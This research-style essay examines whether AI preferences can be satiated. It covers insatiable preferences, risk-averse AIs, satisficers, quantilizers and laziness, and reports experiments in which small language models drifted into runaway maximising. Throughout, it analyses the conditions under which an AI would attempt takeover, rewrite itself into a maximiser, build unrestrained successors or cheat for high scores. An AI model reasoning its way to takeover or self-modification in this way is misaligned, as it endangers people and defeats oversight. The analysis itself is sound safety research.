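The clearest human case is a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She ran the device continuously at 75% of its maximum amplitude, with frequent short bursts at full strength. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, although maximal stimulation brought on heart disturbances and neurological symptoms. She never reached orgasm from these bursts, so she lacked one of the ordinary ends to sexual arousal. Portenoy (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*,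 concludes that people can become addicted to brain stimulation, though a single case can't show how many would.

Artificial sweeteners are a much milder test of the same idea. In *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions*, people rated a sucralose drink as no less sweet or pleasant than a glucose drink, although only the glucose supplied energy. Keramati and Gutkin think animals like calorie-free sweeteners because the taste makes them overestimate how much their need will fall. Taken literally, their model implies that if a glass tastes like 200 calories but supplies none, the person in the pasta example gets a reward of 12 from the first glass, remains just as hungry, and gets 12 from every glass after that.

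People don't behave this way, and sensory-specific satiety is probably part of the reason. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* describes an experiment in which cyclamate, another calorie-free sweetener, made sugar solutions less pleasant nearly as effectively as glucose did. Rolls has also found sensory-specific satiety after foods with little or no energy. People can also learn that a diet drink won't fill them up, and a liter of liquid stretches the stomach whatever is dissolved in it. So sucralose doesn't trigger the signals that follow calories, but it does trigger those that come from tasting and swallowing, while an electrode in the hypothalamus triggers neither.

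### Changing the strength of satiation

Drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 can strengthen satiation without any change to the food. Natural GLP-1 lasts only minutes in the blood, while semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors for days. *Effects of once-weekly semaglutide on appetite, energy intake, control of eating, food preference and body weight in subjects with obesity* (Blundell et al., 2017) reports a trial in which 30 people received semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. When they could eat as much as they liked over a day of test meals, they consumed 24% fewer calories on the drug than on the placebo, and they reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

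The effect may extend to alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session where alcohol was available. In daily life they had less craving and fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. This looks rather like satiation, since they started as often as before and stopped sooner. The trial was small, though, and in *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder*, an earlier trial of a related drug, Klausen and colleagues (2022) found no significant reduction in heavy drinking days among 127 patients. GLP-1 drugs may also reduce the appeal of alcohol directly, which would be a change in the drive more than in satiation.

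Experimenters can increase hunger as well. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice could press a lever to switch on a group of brain cells that promote eating. Mice trained with food present pressed it readily, even when the food was later missing, while mice trained without food rarely pressed it. Activity in these cells was evidently not enjoyable in itself, but it made food more rewarding, and the effect lasted. How much food is enough therefore depends on particular cells and hormones, which can differ between animals and which drugs can alter, so the presence of a drive doesn't determine how strongly satiation will limit it.

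### Boredom

People also stop doing things that have no obvious point of fullness, such as watching videos or playing a game. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a theory of boredom and mental fatigue. A person can usually do only one thing at a time, so continuing one activity means giving up what the alternatives offer, including information that can improve later choices. Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom signals the value of exploring other options in the world, and that fatigue signals the value of resting so that the brain can replay past experience and plan.

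According to an older theory, mental effort uses up some bodily resource, perhaps glucose. Agrawal and colleagues object that visual processing is among the brain's largest uses of glucose, so if the theory were right, recognizing faces should be more tiring than long multiplication. They also cite an experiment in which people did a tedious monitoring task and, partway through, rested, switched to a different task or carried on. Afterwards, those who had rested did best and those who had carried on did worst. Those who had switched did better the less the other task resembled the original.

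The theory gives each action a total value equal to its expected reward plus the value of the information it would bring. The information value is hard to calculate exactly, but a common approximation is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of choices the person has made so far and nᵢ is the number of times they have chosen option i. Suppose someone has spent 90 evenings out of 100 on a video game and 10 on learning the guitar. They expect a reward of 1.0 from the game and 0.5 from the guitar. The information value is about 0.32 for the game and 0.96 for the guitar, so the totals are 1.32 and 1.46, and they choose the guitar.

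In this example, the game is as much fun as it ever was. The person leaves it because they know it well and know the guitar poorly, and a large enough prize for another evening would keep them playing. This kind of boredom also weakens as the alternatives become familiar. After 500 evenings of each, both bonuses would be about 0.17, and if the game's expected reward were still twice the guitar's, the person would go back to the game.

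## Whether an AI's preferences could be satisfied

The hungry diner in Keramati and Gutkin's model stops after two helpings of pasta because a third would go past the set point. If every drive an AI acquired had a set point like this, the AI would eventually have no use for more land, energy or matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. They accept that many of an AI's preferences may be satiable, meaning that resources beyond some amount add nothing. But an AI that also had one insatiable preference, which more resources could always satisfy further, would still want everything it could get.

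The preference for oxygen is an example of a satiable preference. A diver whose scuba gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on dry land don't hoard oxygen canisters. Wealth, pleasant experiences and the admiration of peers are harder to get enough of. The wish to improve the world may have no limit, since someone who saw another cheap and easy way to help would presumably take it. If it has no limit, a person who wants both oxygen and a better world will never run out of uses for resources.

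People are also insatiable by this standard, yet they still put down the diet soda. So Yudkowsky and Soares can grant that an AI might show restraint toward any particular superstimulus. They deny that such restraint, repeated across many preferences, would keep the AI from using up the resources people need.

### Adding preferences together

Suppose an AI values two things, and spends x units of resources on the first and y units on the second. Its total value is

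V = min(x, 10) + 0.01y

where min(x, 10) is the smaller of x and 10. Each unit spent on the first thing adds 1 until the AI has spent 10 units, and then adds nothing. A unit spent on the second thing adds only 0.01, but it always adds that much.

| Resources available | Spent on the first thing | Spent on the second | Share going to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
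| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 | 99.999% |

This split stays the same however weak the second preference is. If each unit of y added 0.0001 instead of 0.01, an AI with 1,000 units to spend would still spend 990 on y, because no other use of them would add more.

Someone who had only watched this AI with 10 units or fewer would see no sign of the second preference. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). A friend who seems to have no ambition has never been offered the universe, so we can't conclude much from the fact that they haven't taken it. This is a fair warning about human modesty in general, but it applies less to sweetness or pornography, since many people have had a nearly unlimited supply of those and stopped anyway.

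Alex Mallen describes a more realistic version of the problem in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). In it, 90% of an AI's motivation comes from wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a high score on each task, and 10% comes from ambitious goals that its developers never intended. If the developers grant the easy wishes, the ambitious goals will determine nearly everything the AI does. But Mallen adds that the AI still has the easy wishes, so the risk of losing its guaranteed high scores will make it much more averse to getting caught than an AI with only ambitious goals.

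Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the messier an AI's goals become, the more likely it is that at least one of its preferences is insatiable. If an AI had 100 preferences, and each independently had a 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them were satiable would be about 0.6%. At 99.9% each, it would be about 90%. Nobody knows the right percentage, and independence is doubtful because a single training process shapes all the preferences and might make all of them satiable or none of them.

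Yudkowsky thinks a preference about everything the AI knows of is simpler than one with extra parts that limit it in space, time and effort. If an AI has a hundred preferences, he expects at least one to benefit from a little more energy, no matter how much the AI already has. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects diminishing returns to be common in AIs, partly because preferences about a small region are easier to specify than preferences about the whole universe. Human goals are mostly local in this way. We can tell whether life on Earth has improved without checking the Andromeda galaxy. But Harms also points out that an agent with local preferences may want to satisfy them everywhere. Even if one garden were enough for each planet, an AI that wanted a garden on every planet would still need a great many planets.

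### Returns that diminish without ending

In the example above, the second preference never weakens, which is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that both preferences have diminishing returns that never reach zero:

V = a ln x + b ln y

An extra unit adds about a/x if the AI spends it on the first thing and b/y if it spends it on the second. The AI does best when these are equal, so it spends a share a/(a + b) of its resources on the first thing, however many it has. With a = 99 and b = 1, it spends 990 out of 1,000 units on the first thing, or 990,000 out of a million, so the share spent on the weaker preference stays at 1% as resources grow.

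This AI would still want more resources, since every doubling adds the same amount of value, (a + b) ln 2. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore be right to call it insatiable. But if its weak preference were for people to live well, people would get 1% of whatever it controlled, which could be far more than they have now. Without that preference, they would get nothing.

The equal treatment of the two preferences is fragile. If V = ln x + 0.01y, the AI stops at 100 units of x, where an extra unit adds only 0.01, the same as a unit of y, and puts all further resources into y. As resources grow, a larger share goes to the preference whose returns diminish most slowly, so a strong preference that levels off quickly can end up with a tiny share.

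### What an AI would risk to get more

An AI that wants more resources won't necessarily take risks to get them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. If we call these values C, S and F, an AI that maximizes expected value will try to seize resources only when its chance of success p satisfies

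p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose the AI's value is bounded at 1 and it already has 0.99. If it tries to seize everything and fails, it ends up with 0. It will try only if its chance of success is above 99%, because it would be risking 0.99 to gain 0.01. If its value instead rose in proportion to its resources, and it held a millionth of the universe, it would try at any chance of success above one in a million.

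The threshold falls if the AI would lose little by failing. An AI that would keep 0.9 after a failed attempt will try if its chance of success is above 90%. The threshold also falls if the AI doubts that it can keep what it has. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will keep providing the 0.99, and expects nothing otherwise, its threshold drops to about 89%.

An AI can be insatiable even if the value it can gain is bounded, because every extra unit could add a little value, in ever smaller amounts that never add up to more than a fixed total. If the earlier AI with V = min(x, 10) + 0.01y has 10 units and would lose all of them by failing, it will take an even chance of seizing more once the prize exceeds 1,010 units. If its second preference could never add more than 0.1 in total, it would take the gamble only if its chance of success were at least 99%, however large the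 prize. An insatiable preference is therefore much less dangerous when it is bounded, at least while the AI has something to lose.

An agent whose value is logarithmic in wealth, and so has no upper bound, is cautious about long shots but willing to take good odds. It will accept an even chance of losing nine tenths of its wealth if success would multiply that wealth by more than ten. To risk the same loss for a 1% chance of success, it would need success to multiply its wealth by more than 10⁹⁹, and no real prize is that large.

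Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill work out a bounded case in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose training AIs to approximate the value function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining the universe and otherwise nothing, or cooperate, with a 51% chance that humans pay it as promised and otherwise nothing. It prefers to cooperate if the promised payment is at least about $394. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would hold out for nearly the whole universe at those odds, and for more than half of it even if it were certain of being paid.

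Changing the 0.01 in the formula to 0.000001 describes a much bolder AI and raises the necessary payment to about $3.94 million. Such an AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it seems almost risk-neutral in small gambles and is noticeably cautious only when the stakes are large. Thornley and MacAskill think it would still be affordable, because a day of work from a superintelligent AI would be worth far more than its daily wage of about $1,000.

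In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon asks whether AIs would be this cautious without special training. She considers AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a limit of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth already provides n copies. If n is about as many as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. If n is vastly larger, the AI may stake everything on the slim chance that undiscovered physics offers access to far more resources. It would then mostly want to run experiments, and doubling its share of the universe wouldn't double its chance of a discovery. Salamon concludes that many possible AIs would want resources less than one might expect.

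People seem to be cautious in the same way. Salamon says that most people, when asked, apparently prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States to a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that diminishing returns to resources are a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. That sounds plausible, although almost nobody has had a decent chance of succeeding, which could also explain it.

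Some evidence suggests that developers could train for such caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training can make language models of 9 to 31 billion parameters more risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The paper does not settle whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

None of this restrains an AI that is sure enough of winning. If the threshold is 99% and the AI's chance is 99.9%, it will go ahead, however small the gain. People on both sides accept this. Salamon says trade ends once escape is likelier than the promised reward, and Thornley and MacAskill say their scheme won't restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs and use their work to align their successors. These earlier AIs would have to worry that an apparent opportunity was a test or that someone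 was watching.

### Making certain and standing guard

A bounded AI is cautious only if it regards its present position as fairly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why an AI with modest wants might not see its position that way. It might never be certain that it has achieved its goal, or it might want to defend something until the end of time. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one car red. It could still spend extra energy making sure that the car was red, and build defenses in case anyone, perhaps distant aliens millions of years from now, tried to paint it blue.

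The need for certainty is the weaker of these two reasons. Suppose the AI is already 99.9999% sure that the car is red. More sensors could make it slightly surer, but even all the resources in the universe could add at most one in a million to that probability. If fighting humanity for those resources carried more than a one-in-a-million risk of losing the car, the AI would do better not to fight. It would still have reason to take resources that nobody could defend.

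Defense is more serious, because small risks add up over time. Suppose an AI living alongside people and rival AIs has a 0.1% chance of losing its red car each year. The chance that it still has the car is about 37% after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years. If the AI cared only about having the car 10,000 years from now, it would try to seize control even with a very small chance of success, provided that success would keep the car safe from then on.

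How much this matters depends on how the AI weighs the future. If it valued each year with the car equally, apart from a 10% annual discount, the same 0.1% risk would still leave it with about 99% of the value of perfect safety. It would then rebel only if its chance of success were above about 99%.

Harms objected to Thornley that even if a salary might give an AI 99.99% of the most it could want, takeover might be the safer way to keep what it has. Someone who thought life on Earth was perfect would press a button guaranteeing that nobody spoiled it rather than a button to trust humans not to. Thornley answered that this assumes a takeover without risk, and that the proper comparison is with a button that gives a 50% chance of the guarantee and a 50% chance of immediate death.

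Thornley agreed that some cautious AIs would press even that button. An AI that was cautious about how much it had at any one time, but not about how long it kept it, would gamble for permanence. One that was cautious about the total value of its future payments would take the salary. By the end of the exchange, Thornley accepted that caution leads to cooperation only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Harms accepted that caution might work when that condition held. They still seemed to disagree about how often it would hold.

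Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether an AI would seize power to prevent disasters. Suppose it wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI will have received its pay and made 394 blue paperclips. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with nothing to offset it. Under their formula, the blue paperclips make the catastrophe about 51 times less bad, so the AI cooperates.

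They give a similar answer to the worry that a cautious AI would seize power to make the future more predictable. In their example, allowing for any amount of unpredictability raises the necessary payment from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

Both calculations assume that payment buys something that keeps its value even if things later go badly. This is reasonable for an AI that values the act of making paperclips, because nobody can undo the act, just as nobody can take back a dinner someone has eaten. It doesn't hold for the owner of the red car, who gets nothing from having once had it. If an AI's preferences are like the owner's, and humans might later undo what it bought, their existence would be a threat that wages couldn't offset. An AI that wants to have certain experiences or complete certain tasks is therefore easier to satisfy than one that wants some part of the world to stay a certain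 way.

### Enough for the AI, too little for anyone else

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a grim outcome for people even if an AI could be fully satisfied. They compare our position to that of chimpanzees, whose forests people clear without wishing them harm. Both chimpanzee species are endangered, although many people care about them and work to protect them. People have plenty of space elsewhere, but they can keep that space and take the forest as well.

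An AI could likewise use Earth as well as the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light, equivalent to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and the AI would also need a reason to leave the gap.

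If the AI is certain to win, bounded value gives it no reason to spare Earth, because gaining a ten-billionth of the maximum is still a gain and there is no risk to set against it. A satisficer, which accepts any outcome above a threshold, could be indifferent to the extra light. When the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, though, even a very faint preference for doing so would be enough. Chimpanzees have done badly despite some human concern, but people lose a lot more by giving up a forest than this AI would lose by giving up a sliver of sunlight.

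Yudkowsky and Soares also list dangers from an AI whose preferences could be fully satisfied. It might need a whole solar system or galaxy before it was satisfied. It might see people as rivals for those resources, or as a threat, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another. And if it needed several solar systems' worth of material, it would start by digging up Earth, because it would already be there.

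Most of these dangers are smaller if the AI wants less. An AI content with the output of one nuclear power plant would have no reason to strip the planet for materials, but it would still have reason to fear a rival that wanted its power plant. Of all the dangers, this fear is the hardest to remove by limiting what the AI wants, though a reliable promise from people not to build a rival might help.

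### Boredom

Boredom also makes people leave things before they've had enough of them. If every capable agent got bored, an AI might drop a superstimulus even if there were no limit to how much it could enjoy the stimulus. Yudkowsky argued against this hope in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities most important to preserve.

According to the essay, human boredom is selective. We don't tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, but we do tire of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers, even if a few pixels change color. Roughly, an activity is boring when we have nothing new to learn from it. Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

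Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would devote many resources to researching better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As discoveries became rarer, it would do less research and keep repeating the best method it had found. Aliens without our kind of boredom might similarly play the most exciting level of the best video game they had found forever.

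Critics reply that exploration is useful to any agent. On this view, boredom is how an efficient search feels to the agent doing it, and an agent stops exploring only when nothing worthwhile is left to find. The paperclip maker seems immune to boredom because it is assumed to have nothing left to discover. Some problems in mathematics have no general method of solution, so if any are relevant to making paperclips, the AI might always have something new to learn.

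The earlier example of the video game and the guitar helps test this reply. If the player follows the same formula from the first evening, and the game is always twice as rewarding, they will choose the guitar on about 36 of the first 1,000 evenings but only about 108 of the first million. The player never stops exploring, but in the long run spends almost every evening on the game.

The formula assumes that the game and the guitar stay equally rewarding. In a changing world, old knowledge goes out of date, so exploration remains worthwhile. An AI with intelligent opponents would have to keep adapting to them. In a fixed game, though, better play often means less variety. Brute-force searches can find the fastest way through some video games, and once a player has it, they have no reason to play any other way.

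The critics are probably right that a capable AI would explore, perhaps for a very long time, but it would be exploring ways to reach its goal. An AI that makes paperclips could try a new factory design every day without ever getting tired of paperclips. Boredom can limit the pursuit of a superstimulus only if the superstimulus itself becomes less attractive with repetition, and the usefulness of exploration doesn't make that happen.

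Training could still produce something closer to human boredom, as evolution did, but the AI might count different things as new. If a change in pixel color were enough to satisfy it, it would look to us as if it never got bored. Even boredom exactly like ours wouldn't necessarily save resources, because people who tire of a game usually want another one, which also takes materials and electricity.

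## Attempts to design AI systems that stop at enough

Nobody knows whether ordinary training would give an AI preferences it can satisfy. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI systems that do a job adequately and then stop, or to find out what a trained AI wants and give it enough of it.

### Satisficers

The simplest such design is a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes one that values paperclips in proportion to their number and is satisfied once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine, so it could stop when it was 90% sure of having made ten. A maximizer with the same values would keep making paperclips as long as it had material, and a maximizer that valued only the first ten would keep recounting them.

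Armstrong argues that a satisficer's contentment offers little protection if it can rewrite itself. Let U be the utility that an agent A cares about, and E the expected value. Then

E(U, if A maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if A satisfices U)

because the maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. The exception is a world where others punish agents for being maximizers. Now suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. If rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier route.

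The inequality shows that a satisficer has no reason to refuse to become a maximizer. It doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer to become one, since a satisficer is indifferent between all options above its threshold. Its choice among those options depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition leaves open. A satisficer that considered small plans first and took the first adequate one might never consider rewriting itself.

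BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, found a case where a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn those down and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. She can reach it only by making herself a maximizer before the toss, because she would then choose the ten if she won, which raises her expected total to nine.

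Other commenters attributed the problem to setting the threshold on the expected number of paperclips. Such an agent would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that valued paperclips only up to the ninth would reject that gamble, and in Sally's place it would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer. But it would already be a maximizer with bounded utility, so it would have the same reasons as the owner of the red car to make sure it had its nine paperclips and to guard them. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever doesn't help much. It could comply by blinding itself, because its expectations would never fall if it never learned anything new.

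*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so that overshooting on average is as bad as falling short. But a 10% chance of a hundred paperclips has the same expected value as ten for certain, so the target alone doesn't rule out extreme plans.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how far an AI's choices can depart from a range of actions that people trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's design, called a quantilizer, might start with the trades a human professional would make and the probability of each. It ranks the trades by expected utility, keeps the top fraction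 q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

If p(a) is the trusted probability of action a, a quantilizer chooses a with probability p(a)/q when a is in the top fraction and never chooses it otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), which is never negative and which the AI's utility ignores. Then

expected cost = Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a) over all actions

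So the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI simply imitated the trusted professional.

Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The least profitable earns $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $1 million. The most profitable one also sets off a crash that costs other people $10 million.

| q | Plans kept | Expected profit | Expected cost to others |
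|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500,500 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | $950,500 | $100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | $995,500 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Keeping the top tenth nearly doubles the profit, and the expected cost remains small by comparison. Keeping only the top hundredth adds $45,000 of profit but $900,000 of cost. This is the worst case the bound allows, because the harmful plan is also the most profitable. If it were the least profitable, every quantilizer in the table with q below 1 would discard it.

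According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no way of choosing actions gives higher expected utility than quantilizing if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

Quantilizing also deals fairly well with Armstrong's problem. If one in a million trusted plans involved building an unrestrained successor, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan in each decision. Over millions of decisions, it could still choose such a plan hundreds of times.

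Small risks can add up within a single project too. Garrett Baker, commenting on Henage's *Laziness in AI* (2022), imagines an AI whose every action has a 0.1% chance of being the next of ten steps toward building a bomb. If nothing undoes the earlier steps, the AI will finish the bomb after about 10,000 actions on average. A quantilizer's bound also weakens over many steps. An AI that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times as likely as it was before quantilizing.

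Choosing between whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the bound is weak for hard tasks. If only one in a billion of the plans people might propose would cure a disease, q has to be about a billionth for the AI to have a good chance of picking one that works. The bound then allows the expected harm to be about a billion times higher than under imitation. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do and want done somewhat better.

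### Laziness

Henage suggests making an AI lazy by penalizing hard work. At any time, half of the utility still available to the AI would depend on keeping its work below some limit for the next hour. Another commenter, Jon Garcia, suggests penalizing the energy a plan uses. An AI whose goal was to see people smile might then say something friendly to everyone rather than wire up their facial muscles, which would take far more energy.

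Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of a very lazy person who seems safe to be around but sees a chance to create a servant that will work for them tirelessly, forever. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they add that an AI wouldn't need to dislike work for this to happen. Even an AI that stopped once a job was done might find that building a harder-working mind, or curing itself of laziness, was as easy as any other way of doing the job.

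This argument works well against an AI that cares only about finishing the job and sparing itself effort. It works less well against an AI that minds excess. An AI that wanted exactly ten paperclips to exist would have strong reason not to build a servant that made billions. A reply in the comments on Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* makes two similar points: building a servant takes effort, and its builder is responsible for whatever it does. The effort might be trivial for a very capable AI, so the second point matters more, but it helps only if the AI regards the servant's excesses as its own.

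Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human laziness hides large ambitions. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they recall asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether a friendly genie could talk them into wiping out malaria. The imagined genie gives people what they actually want and lists the side effects in advance, in order of importance. Anyone it could persuade is held back by the difficulty of changing the world, and an AI that could make large changes with little effort would lack that restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares note elsewhere that many lazy people grab resources eagerly in board games.

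The genie example, like Yudkowsky's example of the friend who was never offered the universe, is less informative about superstimuli. Someone who is full after three doughnuts will turn down a fourth even if a genie offers it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the commercial objection in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* They point out that some models have acted a bit lazy and that AI companies retrained them to push harder. They expect this to continue because harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, require more initiative. They guess that companies wouldn't pay for training that penalizes an AI for doing too much, but they also consider the case of a large international project that might.

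They predict that even then, the training would produce "something like a surface patch". The AI would talk like a lazy person and might really be somewhat lazy, but the laziness would disappear as developers pushed it toward tasks like curing cancer, or as it reflected on and modified itself. Their main reason is that "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than laziness is. A lazy planner has to push a little but not too much, avoid building anything that pushes harder, and avoid trying too hard to push by exactly the right amount. They describe the example of the lazy person with the servant as a simplification of this deeper reason.

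Yudkowsky and Soares's surface patch is a prediction about AI systems that don't exist yet. They justify it with a claim about simplicity, which they base on a recurring lesson from research on the problem, but they don't offer a way to measure simplicity. Having enough may be simple to specify, since the homeostatic reward formula needs little more than a set point. But the diner in that model still maximizes reward, and the formula doesn't stop the diner from building a servant to guard tomorrow's pasta. Their claim is stronger if they mean that a complete set of limits on effort, helpers and precautions is complicated.

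### Language models with set points

Experiments on existing models can test the more modest question of whether an AI told to keep a quantity at a certain level will do so. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-based simulations. They ran each model ten times on each simulation, for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current state, the full history and its latest rewards, and output one or two numbers.

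In the simplest task, each model had to keep one bodily quantity near a target. It chose how much to eat, and then the level rose or fell at random. It earned one point per unit eaten, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models generally did well.

The next task had two such quantities. They were independent and food was unlimited, so the model only had to do the first task twice over. But both models often let one quantity rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then added to the second quantity at every step for the rest of the trial, leaving it 227 units above its target.

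In another trial the same model increased its helpings by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then the second quantity was nearly 11,000 units above its target. At that step the model earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

A third task replaced set points with diminishing returns. The model could add up to ten units a step to two running totals. Each extra unit earned less than the last, and a penalty applied if the totals drifted apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first total. It finished with 1,076 units in the first and 154 in the second. According to the reward formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 in the second total. By then, the penalty for the imbalance was 460 points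 a step.

The remaining task was to harvest potatoes that regrew faster when more were left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too many, while GPT-4o mini took too few. At the end of one trial, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of two, three and four potatoes, although the crop had reached its maximum of 20.

It is hard to say how often the models drifted into maximizing one quantity. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate, and they note that some trials went well to the end. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, has only a rough verdict for each model and task:

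| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a set point | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two quantities with set points | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two totals with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded with a hint |
| Regrowing potatoes | Partly failed | Partly failed |

The hint to the model was that balancing the two totals was beneficial. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue for examining individual trials because failures begin at different steps and affect different quantities, so averaging would hide them. This is a fair objection to averaging, but they could still have counted the failed trials.

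The February 2026 revision of the paper includes no results for newer models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were small, cheap models in 2024, and models have improved so much since then that newer ones may not fail in the same way.

The researchers suggest several causes. A model may copy the pattern in its own recent answers. It may have learned in training to maximize whenever it is unsure. Training that simply adds up the scores for different goals may also reward the model for putting all its effort into one of them.

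The models' behavior in these trials looks most like copying. Food was unlimited, so a model that wanted as much of the second quantity as possible could have asked for a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini raised its requests by five at a time. In the last step of that trial, it made up a shortfall of six in the first quantity by eating exactly six. The repetitive potato harvests are hard to explain as a craving for more, since the model was taking too few. A later version of the *BioBlue* abstract also favors this explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behavior appears only when there is more than one goal.

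If copying is the cause, these models failed to carry out a limited goal over a long task, and we can't infer that they had an unlimited one. An AI that filled someone's warehouse with potatoes would do much the same harm in either case. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes building set points and diminishing returns into training rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also expect such training to favor balance, but they haven't tested it, because their experiments put these rewards only in the prompt.

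### Giving an AI what it already wants

Under Alex Mallen's proposal for Redwood Research, developers would satisfy an AI's unintended but easily met preferences, such as a desire for high scores, on condition that the AI doesn't act against the developers. This doesn't require designing a new kind of agent.

Mallen compares such wishes to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person. But almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without doing so. An AI that wants high scores might likewise cheat if honest work didn't reliably earn them.

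Hunger can also make a dog work harder for a trainer who controls the food, but if a bag of food has spilled nearby, a hungry dog will be less interested in the trainer than a well-fed dog would be. Mallen thinks a score-seeking AI is in a similar position when it does research that people can't grade reliably, because impressing the grader may be easier than solving the problem.

To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI real choices during its ordinary work. They would first fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment or an average score. The AI would then choose between two options:

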